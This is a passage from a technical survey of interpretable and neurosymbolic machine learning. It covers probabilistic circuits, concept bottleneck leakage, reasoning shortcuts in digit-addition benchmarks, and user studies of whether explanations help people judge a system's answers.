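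*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) attributed the false certainty to the training method. The 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule. When Faronius and Dos Martires added examples that break it, using a handwritten 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off, the independent model did not show this bias. A network with one output for each of the four combinations did show it. For every permitted input, the permitted combination that was most probable at the start tended to absorb the probability of the other two.

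*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replies that this task reveals the digits. An example that breaks the rule must show two 1s, and a network that recognises 1s can work out the 0s. The researchers therefore tried a task whose labels do not determine the digits. The system receives two images, each a 0 or a 1, and predicts whether the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gets correct answers from a correct rule but gives the concepts the wrong meanings.

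All 20 of the independent models learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them had swapped the digits. The models were highly confident in their readings whether or not they had swapped them. Since the labels don't show which reading is right, a well-calibrated model would give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differ. An independent model can't do this, for the same reason it can't represent the blurred sign. If it gave each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, it would also give "the digits differ" a probability of 0.5 and would no longer solve the task.

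The researchers compared the independent model with two more expressive ones. The joint model has one output per combination, and the sequential model predicts the second digit after seeing its own prediction for the first. The usual training loss rewards the total probability of all combinations that give the right answer. The alternative loss rewards spreading the probability evenly over those combinations. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

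| Model and loss | Traffic lights: digits read correctly | Traffic lights: calibration error | "Do they differ?": calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.2 points | 55.0 points |
| Joint, usual loss | 69.3% | 29.7 points | 45.0 points |
| Joint, even loss | 75.7% | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Sequential, usual loss | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 55.0 points |
| Sequential, even loss | 88.8% | 15.0 points | 10.2 points |

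All five gave the right final answer more than 99% of the time on both tasks. The table supports the claim that an independent model can't express this uncertainty. The sequential model can, but with the usual loss it was just as overconfident. The even loss removed most of this overconfidence but made the sequential model worse on the traffic lights, where the labels do determine the digits. A designer would therefore need to know in advance whether the labels determine the concepts. Labelling some of the concepts directly, as Chen and colleagues do, removes the need to know this.

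### Ways to represent dependence

Marra and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice, and point out that graphical models and Markov logic have always represented joint distributions. DeepProbLog can too, if the programmer adds an unobserved fact. For the blurred sign, this fact would be a coin toss that chooses between "red octagon" and "blue circle", and so determines both colour and shape. In their 2025 reply, van Krieken and colleagues say that researchers rarely do this, because standard benchmarks come with fixed programs. Park's hidden classes work similarly, and the number of classes limits how much dependence they can represent.

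van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, avoid fixing the number of classes by filling in the concepts over several steps. All the concepts start out hidden. At each step, a network predicts the hidden ones independently of each other, but it takes into account those already revealed. For the blurred sign, it might first draw "red" with probability 0.5 and then, knowing that the sign is red, predict "octagon" with near certainty. Each step assumes independence, but the finished combinations do not.

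On a version of digit addition whose labels leave the digits ambiguous, the better-calibrated of their two versions read 71% of the digits correctly, compared with 43% for DeepProbLog. Its calibration error was 5 percentage points instead of 69. Results on dashboard-camera images were more mixed:

| Method | Score for driving actions | Score for concepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 points |
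| BEARS, several independent models combined | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 points |
| Diffusion | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 points |

The scores are out of 100. Both methods that represent dependence roughly doubled the concept score but scored slightly lower on actions. Even so, with a concept score below 20, an explanation built from these concepts would often be wrong.

The diffusion model can't compute its most likely answer exactly, so it estimates it by drawing several sets of concepts, running the program on each and taking the most frequent result. This removes the limit on what the model can represent. The estimates were good enough for large problems. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, the system found the optimal route 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best earlier method.

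### Circuits that need too many nodes

Probabilistic circuits give exact answers, but for some distributions they have to be enormous because each product node can only multiply functions of separate variables, a constraint called decomposability.

Suppose each of 20 lamps is on exactly when its own switch is on, and every setting of the switches is equally likely. A circuit that first separates the switches from the lamps needs a different product for each of the 1,048,576 settings. A circuit that keeps each lamp with its switch needs only 20 small parts, each with one product for "both on" and one for "both off". The right split keeps this circuit small, but for some distributions every split separates many variables that depend on each other.

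de Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, collect theorems that make this precise. One of them can be stated for rules of the form "a or b", such as "at least one of these two lamps is on". There is an infinite family of lists of such rules with the following property. The length of each list grows only polynomially with the number of variables, n. But any decomposable circuit with non-negative weights that gives positive probability to exactly the combinations obeying the list has a size that grows exponentially with n. A random field can represent the same rules compactly, with one score per rule, but computing its exact answers may then be very slow.

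*On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) describes a fairly simple distribution that no small decomposable circuit can represent, even though its marginals are easy to compute by other means. This result does not rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes the usual strategy for learning a circuit from data as finding the best approximation that keeps the calculations tractable. Someone who learns a circuit this way would usually notice the limit on expressiveness as less accurate probabilities rather than an explosion in the circuit's size.

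#### What negative weights recover

With positive weights, the terms in a sum can't cancel, so every product in the sum has to be zero for every impossible combination. Negative weights let terms cancel. For example, a − b is zero whenever a and b are equal, even if neither is zero. Because the total can then be negative and a probability can't, a squared circuit squares the total.

Squaring a circuit keeps the calculations tractable if the circuit splits each group of variables the same way wherever that group appears, a property called structured decomposability. Loconte and colleagues proved in 2024 that, within this class, some distributions have small squared circuits but need exponentially large circuits with positive weights.

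Wang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that squared circuits can also be exponentially larger than circuits with positive weights. In their example, n yes-or-no values form a binary number, and the probability is proportional to that number plus one. The combination 101 is the number 5, so its weight is 6. For three values a, b and c, a circuit with positive weights computes the weight as 1 + 4a + 2b + c, and each extra variable adds one term. A squared circuit must first compute a square root of the weight, which they showed requires exponential size.

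They also designed circuits that add up several squares and include both kinds as special cases. These circuits can be exponentially smaller than either kind, and they outperformed both on a range of tabular and image data. Exact queries can require a circuit as large as the square of the original's size, so 1,000 connections might become about a million.

De Colnet and Mengel describe functions that a short formula can compute but that need exponentially large circuits with structured decomposability, even when negative weights allow subtraction. The functions come from networks of variables in which each variable has few links, but dividing the network roughly in half always cuts many links.

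#### Circuits with easy explanations

Selective circuits, in which only one input to each sum node can be non-zero, make the most probable explanation easy to find but are more restricted than other decomposable circuits. De Colnet and Mengel cite a family of functions that decomposable circuits can represent in polynomial size, while selective ones need a size of at least 2 to the power of a constant times √n. Allowing subtraction doesn't reduce this size, because a sum with one non-zero term has nothing to cancel. They prove that reversing the sign of every negative constant in a selective circuit leaves its output unchanged.

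These limits are unlikely to explain the accuracy that Chen and colleagues lost on animal photographs. Their attributes have only 3,402 combinations, so a table could list them all. Exponential size becomes a practical problem when there are many variables, as in text.

In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why circuits predict text less well than Transformers, the networks behind current language models. One cause is that circuits average probabilities. A hidden Markov model's prediction for the next word, for example, is a weighted average of its states' predictions. If no state gives "winter" a probability above 0.2, the average can't exceed 0.2, even when the context makes "winter" almost certain. A Transformer adds up scores before converting them to probabilities, which allows much sharper predictions.

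Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output. It performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer on a small collection of text. On a larger one, it improved but still performed worse than the Transformer. The new output is not a sum of products, so the exact one-pass calculations described earlier no longer apply to the model as a whole.

The other cause is that a circuit with structured decomposability splits word positions the same way for every sentence, while a Transformer can link different positions in each one. Zhao and colleagues proved that circuits that can use several splits are strictly more expressive, but found them hard to train.

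### Trees that repeat themselves

Suppose a machine starts only if an even number of its 20 switches are on. Changing any one switch changes whether it starts, so a tree that tests one switch at a time must test all 20 on every path and needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. The lorry example is the same problem with two switches.

A decision diagram also tests one switch at a time, but its paths can join, so the only distinction it needs after each switch is whether the count so far is even or odd. It has one node for the first switch, two for each of the other 19 and two for the answers, which makes 41. A circuit can use the same method, but an ordinary graphical model over the switches alone can't. *Sum-Product Networks* (2012) gives the even-number distribution as an example of one that such models can't represent compactly.

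Trees have the same trouble with rules that are more common in practice than whether a count is even. Suppose a bank offers ten ways to qualify for a loan, each with two conditions, such as "has a guarantor and owns property". Missing either condition rules out that way of qualifying. In a tree, the path for a missing guarantor and the path for missing property each need their own copy of every later question. Any tree for this rule has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves for refused applicants, while a diagram needs 20 questions.

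The smaller model does not always give a shorter explanation. The diagram for the switches fits on a page, but every path through it has 20 tests. A tree that can test a weighted sum of the switches needs only 21 leaves, one for each possible count, and at most five tests per case. The sum is easy to understand because every switch has the same weight, so it is just the number of switches that are on. The soft trees also gained expressiveness by testing weighted sums, but theirs had hundreds of unequal weights and no such simple meaning.

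### What the repairs take from readability

Schwartz and colleagues argue that trees, rule lists and weighted sums are readable only because they strongly restrict which functions a model can express. Most methods for recovering expressiveness loosen a restriction, which makes some part of the model harder to read.

Adding the missing concept is the simplest repair. If the hybrid confuses one speed limit with another, the designer can add the number on the sign as a concept. The new concept needs labels, makes explanations longer and multiplies the number of combinations to sum over, but the explanations stay in terms that people understand. This only works if someone can identify and name the missing concept.

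Concept embeddings replace each concept's probability with a list of numbers. In the original 2022 version, the network computes two lists from the photograph for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and averages them, weighted by the concept's probability. If "red" has a probability of 0.8, its "present" list is (2, 1) and its "absent" list is (0, −1), the model passes on 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0, −1) = (1.6, 0.6).

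These numbers can differ between two red signs, so they can also record whether the sign reads 30 or 80, and the accuracy cap no longer applies. Chen and colleagues observe that embeddings improve accuracy but significantly reduce interpretability, because the individual numbers have no meaning. A prediction explained by "red" might depend on the number on the sign. A correction doesn't fully solve this, because the "present" list it selects still comes from the photograph and can still encode the number on the sign.

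A side channel keeps the concepts as single values and adds unnamed units that also feed into the answer. In the example with a cap of 92.5%, a side channel could in principle settle the 15% of cases that the concepts leave open. But training may also lead the model to use the channel for the other 85%, and the concepts would then appear to determine the answer when they don't. Randomly switching off part of the channel during training, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling's remainder, makes the model rely more on the concepts. If the model instead defers to a second network, the user knows which cases the readable part did not decide.

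Richer circuits keep the named concepts but change how the model combines them. A user can still get exact marginal and conditional probabilities. But a negative weight can't be read as a proportion, whereas a weight of 0.3 in an ordinary circuit can mean that a group makes up 30% of cases. Hidden classes keep their weights readable as probabilities, though someone still has to work out what each class represents. For users who need exact answers more than an account of every step, richer circuits may have the fewest drawbacks of the repairs that don't require a new concept.

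### Is there a trade-off at all?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. A list of three short rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

More generally, she argues that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed this idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They measure the share of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one, and argue that when this share is large, a simpler class is likely to contain a good model too. Computing the share directly is usually impractical,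 but similar accuracy across several quite different learning methods is a rough sign that it is large.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues link the accuracy lost by using a simple model to how predictable the outcome is. Whether a person will be arrested again depends on many things that no record contains, so even the best model makes many errors, and a complicated model has little to gain over a simple one. By contrast, a clear photograph of an animal usually shows which animal it is, so a complicated model can use fine detail that a simple one misses.

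Predictability only partly explains the measured gaps on images, because the gaps vary among tasks that all have fairly predictable answers. The best hybrids by Chen and colleagues matched a plain network on digits and road signs but fell 3.3 percentage points behind on faces and 6.1 on animals. The best bird bottleneck by Koh and colleagues was 2.4 points behind. Whether people can name the differences between classes probably matters too, because digits and road signs differ in a few named ways, while animals also differ in ways that are hard to list. The neural-backed tree lost only 0.6 points on ImageNet, but it used the network's own features and was not limited to named concepts.

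These gaps show what particular designs lost with particular lists of concepts, and a better list might lose less, so they don't refute the argument by Semenova and colleagues that a simple, accurate model exists. But that argument doesn't help anyone find the model, and a mathematically simple model may still use features that nobody can name. For photographs, most of the difficulty is in finding features that people can name.

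Recent results on tabular data are mixed, although such data should suit Rudin's argument best because its columns already have names. Landi and colleagues' trees, which can compare a case with examples, performed about as well as tree ensembles. For bridge maintenance, following a single rule cost 3% more than following a neural network's policy. But in Schwartz and colleagues' spam filter, making a tree classify 80% of the e-mails lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 83.0%.

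Even a large performance gap on tabular data may not be due to expressiveness. On the intensive-care records of Cho and colleagues, an ordinary decision tree did much worse than XGBoost, but their own frozen tree, with updated predictions at its leaves, would probably have come close. The ordinary tree therefore probably fell short because of how it was trained, not because a small tree can't represent a good predictor.

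## When concepts carry hidden information or the wrong meaning

Leakage makes an explanation incomplete. For instance, if the colour score also carries information about the number on the sign, the explanation "red, circle" omits that information. With a reasoning shortcut, the explanation is false because the network has attached the concept names to the wrong things. Measuring accuracy on the final answer doesn't detect either problem, since leakage tends to raise accuracy and a shortcut leaves it unchanged.

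### How a concept score becomes a code

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), give the example of a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, fur and a tail. Both animals have both, so the true values are no help. Suppose the network gives "fur" a score of 0.61 for cats and 0.58 for dogs. A user would read either score as "probably has fur". But the second half of the model can learn the formula:

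P(cat) = σ(200 × (fur score − 0.595))

Here σ is the function that soft trees use to turn a total into a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives 0.95 for a cat and 0.05 for a dog, so the fur score encodes the species.

Joint training rewards hiding information about the answer in concept scores. With equal numbers of cats and dogs and the usual logarithmic measure of error, lowering the dogs' fur score from 0.61 to 0.58 raises the average concept error by only 0.025 but cuts the average error in the answer from 0.69 to 0.05. User corrections can then produce wrong answers. If a user confirms that a dog has fur, the score becomes 1 and the model is certain that the dog is a cat.

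*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values would give 50% accuracy. They first trained the concept network without odd/even labels, then trained a second network on its scores, which reached 69% accuracy.

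The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance differs from digit to digit. The score correlated with the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72), and an image's position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries between images, leaked information, and using more of them leaked more.

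Mahinpei and colleagues also tested some remedies. In one task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two would allow an area under the curve of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not help reliably, because the unit did not always learn that concept. In a separate digit task, making the concept scores uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. Passing on only hard labels helps more, but many hard labels together can still leak information, since ten yes-or-no values can separate images into up to 1,024 groups.

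### Right species, wrong concepts

Havasi and colleagues measured what leakage does to explanations on the bird photographs. Their hard models draw yes-or-no values for the concepts many times and average the resulting answers, so the second half never receives a probability. In the last version in the table, the network predicts concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
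|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard values, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second model identified the species about as often as the first, but it almost never got all 112 concepts right. That measure is strict, because a single wrong concept counts as a failure. Still, a developer who looked only at the last column would see almost no difference between the models.

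When the researchers corrected concepts, the hard models improved but the jointly trained models got worse. The jointly trained models still misidentified birds after receiving every true value. Predicting concepts in sequence took more computation, and each pass through a set of hospital records took 173 seconds instead of 27.

The near match between 81.4% and 81.7% in the last row is only limited reassurance, because the bird labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A network that recognised the species first and then filled in that species' usual concepts would also produce a near match.

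For incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, which the system can use or ignore for each prediction. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I is mutual information, y the answer, c the true concepts and x the input. A value of 1 means the concepts contain all the information about the answer that is in the input. In their tests, corrections still worked with the side channel in place.

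### Finding leakage with trees and other measures

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that predicted concepts ĉ provide about the answer beyond the true concepts c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. Their method locates leakage in three steps:

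1. Train a decision tree on the true concept values, and separately train a network to predict the concepts.
2. At each leaf, try to grow the tree further, now using the network's probabilities for the concepts already tested on that path. Keep the same minimum number of cases per leaf.
3. Measure how much each new split reduces uncertainty about the answer.

The original tree had already used the true values as far as it could, so the method attributes any new split to leakage. Suppose a leaf contains 50 birds of each of two species, so the uncertainty about a bird's species is 1 bit. If a split on the "solid breast" probability produces two groups of 50, each with 45 birds of one species and five of the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the leakage is the difference of 0.53 bits.

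In a real case, the original tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A developer who finds such a split knows which birds it affects and can look for a missing concept that would separate them without relying on hidden information.

Confining leakage to these extra splits lowers accuracy. With only 45 of the bird concepts available, the original tree was 46.5% accurate and the extended one 47.4%. A tree that could use probabilities at every split reached 55.6%, and a plain network reached 84.4%.

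Other tests compare whole models. Debole and colleagues train one simple classifier on true concepts and another on predicted ones, adding concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, those concepts are leaking extra information. Park retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the images or answers. A model that still predicts the answer well must be using something other than the concepts' meanings. Park's model showed no sign of leakage in this test, but a label-free bottleneck, which passes on continuous concept scores, leaked strongly.

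A low leakage score does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by leakage, measured as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, one with concept embeddings 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Each score comes from a single training run.

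Training can also penalise leakage directly. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model trained with such a penalty had 30% less leakage about the answer (a score of 0.145, down from 0.208) and 51% less concept error. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the concepts in a tree, so that each decision uses only the concepts at its own node. The paper proves that random concepts keep the classes separable in an ordinary bottleneck once their number is proportional to the length of the image's numerical description. A tree with 20 inner nodes needs about 20 times as many to keep the classes separable at every node. Because real concepts are not random, this shows that the tree is harder to exploit but does not rule out leakage.

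### Is leakage acceptable if corrections still work?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should not try to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy and its concepts cannot fully explain the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the concepts and answers stay accurate and corrections still help. The paper proposes encouraging benign leakage by training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

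This argument is good when the goal is accuracy or corrections, but weaker when the goal is explanation. A strict bottleneck with a missing concept will make mistakes, but the concepts it lists account for its answers. A leaky model may reach the right answer using information outside its listed concepts, which a user cannot check.

It is also harder to guarantee that corrections help than this proposal suggests. Suppose a network reads a handwritten 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, so their sum, 12, is still right. Correcting only the first digit changes the sum to 11, and correcting both restores 12. Users rarely check every concept, so they may stop at the wrong sum. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, examined two conditions meant to make leakage benign. The side channel should hold whatever the concepts lack, and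 each concept's own information should stay in its own score. They proved that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, while corrections can still increase its average error by any amount.

Verghese and colleagues found that training for the case where every concept is correct did not reliably prevent errors from increasing when only some concepts were corrected. They therefore added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. With both methods, corrections increased the error substantially less often and by substantially less, without lowering accuracy.

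### Right sums from wrong digits

Leakage requires the second half of the model to learn to decode information hidden in the concepts. Fixed rules, such as those of a DeepProbLog program, cannot learn to do this, but they allow reasoning shortcuts when the network learns its concepts only from final answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as any model can but does not match the true concepts. Further training on the same answers cannot remove the shortcut, because the error on them is already as low as it can be.

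If a car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes it stop whenever it should. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that this kind of shortcut can survive even if the training data contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into people.

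Digit addition shows how completely the meanings can change. One benchmark by Marconato and colleagues, MNIST-EvenOdd, trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. The table gives eight pairs of this kind and the readings of a network that has learned a shortcut:

| Digits shown | True sum | Network's reading | Network's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6 | 6 | 5, 1 | 6 |
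| 2, 8 | 10 | 7, 3 | 10 |
| 4, 6 | 10 | 9, 1 | 10 |
| 4, 8 | 12 | 9, 3 | 12 |
| 1, 5 | 6 | 6, 0 | 6 |
| 3, 7 | 10 | 8, 2 | 10 |
| 1, 9 | 10 | 6, 4 | 10 |
| 3, 9 | 12 | 8, 4 | 12 |

The network gets every sum right but misreads every digit. Each pair has one digit below 5, which the network reads as 5 too high, and one digit of 5 or more, which it reads as 5 too low, so the errors cancel. Its explanation for the fourth pair, "9 + 3 = 12", is correct arithmetic but uses the wrong digits. Given a 1 and a 2, which never appeared together in training, it would answer 13.

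### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues count the possible solutions by checking every consistent way of reading the concepts:

number of solutions = Σ_α (1 if rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every training combination g, otherwise 0)

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α(g) is the combination the network outputs, and the rule turns a combination into an answer. Every solution except the intended one is a shortcut. The formula assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

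For the eight pairs, the count depends heavily on how we build and train the network:

| Training conditions | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| One network reads both images together | 15,752,961 |
| The same network reads each image separately | 36 |
| As above, with labels for the 4s | 6 |
| As above, with labels for the 4s and the 9s | 1 |
| One network reads both images together, and must also give the product | 256 |
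| The same network reads each image separately, and must also give the product | 1 |

The first number is so large because the network can read each pair as any two digits with the right sum. Seven readings give a sum of 6, nine give 10 and seven give 12, and the reading of one pair doesn't restrict the others.

Reading each image separately forces a 4 to have the same meaning wherever it appears. If the network reads it as 5, it must read 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 to keep the sums right, and these readings determine 0 and 2. Only six readings of the even digits and six of the odd digits remain. This remedy adds little overhead, but it suits only concepts that the network can recognise independently of one another. It can also fail, since a shared network can still swap 0 and 1 in the previous section's task of deciding whether two digits differ.

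Labelling the 4s is then enough to identify all the even digits, and labelling the 9s is enough to identify the odd ones. This task needs labels for only two digits, but a task whose concepts constrain each other less may need labels for nearly all its concepts.

Adding a second task, such as multiplication, helps because a false reading that preserves sums usually changes products. The network in the earlier table would give 27 as the product of 4 and 8. If one network reads both images together, it can still swap the two digits in each pair, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 readings. Adding a task requires finding one that uses the same concepts and collecting answers for it.

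For large sets of rules, even checking whether a shortcut exists may be impractical. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. It also shows that rules can distinguish concept values from each other and still permit a shortcut in which several values change places in a cycle. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) separates the shortcuts that symmetries in the rules permit from those that a particular network can represent and those that training selects.

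### What training finds

Counting the readings that fit the data does not show which one training will find. When Marconato and colleagues trained on all 100 pairs of digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog models that fitted the sums well had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the same network processed each image separately.

With fewer pairs, this restriction was not enough. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for DeepProbLog models that already used it. The second benchmark, MNIST-AddMul, has only three training pairs:

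| Benchmark | Training | Answers | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd | Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd | Some digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd | Digit labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| EvenOdd | Digit labels, entropy and reconstruction penalties | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| AddMul | Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| AddMul | Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| AddMul | Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |

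The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all ten digits equally often. The reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the images from the concepts and a description of the handwriting. Neither can rule out the shortcut in the earlier table, which uses every digit and never merges two of them. This may be why each penalty alone left the digit score at 0.1. Digit labels alone also failed, so training can miss the right reading even when labels favour it.

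Marconato and colleagues found that shortcuts also occur outside DeepProbLog, in systems that use rules only as a training penalty. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that this happens because softening the rules usually preserves the wrong solutions along with the right one. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, in which a model satisfies rules trivially. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian cannot break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

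On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A bottleneck with extra unnamed units scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts, so DeepProbLog's rules brought no clear gain on either measure, although they are guaranteed to hold for the actions it predicts.

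### Showing doubt about the concepts

When the data do not determine what a concept means, a model's probabilities can at least show the ambiguity. In the eight-pair task, a shared network could classify a 4 as any digit from 4 to 9. If a model gave each of these six options a probability of one in six, users would see that they should not trust its digits. Developers would also see what to label, since labels for the 4s would determine the other even digits too.

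The model has to represent these uncertainties jointly, because reading a 4 as a 5 requires reading a 6 as a 5. The diffusion model by van Krieken and colleagues can do this. BEARS, the other method that was better calibrated than DeepProbLog on driving scenes, combines several independent models. If the models have learned different shortcuts, they predict the same sum but different digits, so their average is less confident about the digits. If they had all learned the same shortcut, their average would be as confident as each model alone.

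### Which tests help, and which designs need them most

The most direct test for shortcuts is to compare predicted concepts with the labels on a few examples. One labelled image of each digit would expose the network that reads 4 as 9. The examples should include combinations missing from the training data, because a network can learn to recognise a concept only when it appears with the concepts that usually accompany it. Reusing the concepts in another task, such as multiplication, is also a good test and requires no concept labels.

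Corrections can reveal both problems. In the cat and dog example, confirming a dog's fur changed the answer to "cat". If the network with the digit shortcut reads 4 and 8 as 9 and 3, correcting the first digit changes its sum from the correct 12 to 7. One such case proves little, since ordinary errors can also cancel out, but if true values often make the answers worse, the concepts probably do not match their names. Another test for leakage is to replace the probabilities with hard labels and measure how much accuracy falls, although some of the loss may come from discarding real uncertainty.

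Designs with concept embeddings, side channels or joint training that gives little weight to concept errors are the most exposed to leakage. A hard tree that learns from predicted scores is also exposed, because it can place a threshold at 0.595 instead of 0.5. ConceptTree's threshold of 0.578 for "bread inside microwave" is not evidence of leakage, but the path alone could not rule leakage out. A related problem appeared in an ordinary bottleneck, where the small leftover scores of absent concepts accounted for more than half of the total effect under CCW-Net's causal measure.

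The road-sign recogniser's formula is better protected, because an answer's probability can change by no more than the attribute probabilities do. A change from 0.58 to 0.61 could therefore do little more than decide between nearly tied answers. The last stage of training is the weak point, because it does not check the attributes against their labels. Systems that learn concepts only from answers are the most vulnerable to shortcuts, especially when many combinations of concepts give the same answer.

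## Whether the explanations help the people who use them

An explanation may not help anyone make better decisions, even when every concept in it is accurately named. The DARPA programme aimed for users to trust AI systems "appropriately", in Gunning and Aha's words, which in practice means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

### What the studies measure

Most studies record how often people get a task wrong and how long they take. Many also record how often people agree with the system, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If explanations persuade people to accept five more of the right answers and five more of the wrong ones, agreement rises by 10 percentage points but people make as many errors as before. A study therefore has to count agreement with right and wrong answers separately. *Behavioral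 Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that even these separate counts don't show whether someone had good reason to rely on the system or simply complied.

Other studies test whether people can predict what the system will do. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict what it would be if the input changed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to measure understanding, and distinguishes it from studies of how well people and a system perform together. The distinction matters because someone may correctly predict that a system will answer "stop sign" without knowing whether that answer is right.

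Because studies with people are hard to scale, some researchers now use language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the explanations would help a person.

### Questions about cooking videos

Roy and colleagues tested their cutset-network hybrid on 80 online workers. Each worker answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos, such as "Does the person cut a carrot?". Everyone could watch the video and see the system's answer, and half also saw its explanations (video segments, ranked activities and component probabilities). After each question, the interface revealed the right answer, so people could learn how much to rely on the system.

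The real system was more than 92% accurate, which would have left few mistakes to catch. The researchers therefore selected questions so that it was right exactly 80% of the time. After removing two outliers, they compared 38 people who saw explanations with 40 who did not. Explanations reduced the error rate from 13.1% to 9.7% and roughly halved the time people took. Both groups did better than the 20% error rate they would have had by accepting every answer.

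The breakdown shows where the improvement came from:

| Share of all answers | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right, person right | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| System right, person wrong | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| System wrong, person right | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| System wrong, person wrong | 4.3% | 3.8% |

People who saw explanations rejected fewer of the system's right answers, which accounts for the whole improvement. They also caught slightly fewer of its mistakes, though the difference was not statistically significant. This estimate is imprecise because each person saw only four wrong answers. The results are consistent with anything from a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of mistakes people caught to a rise of about 7.

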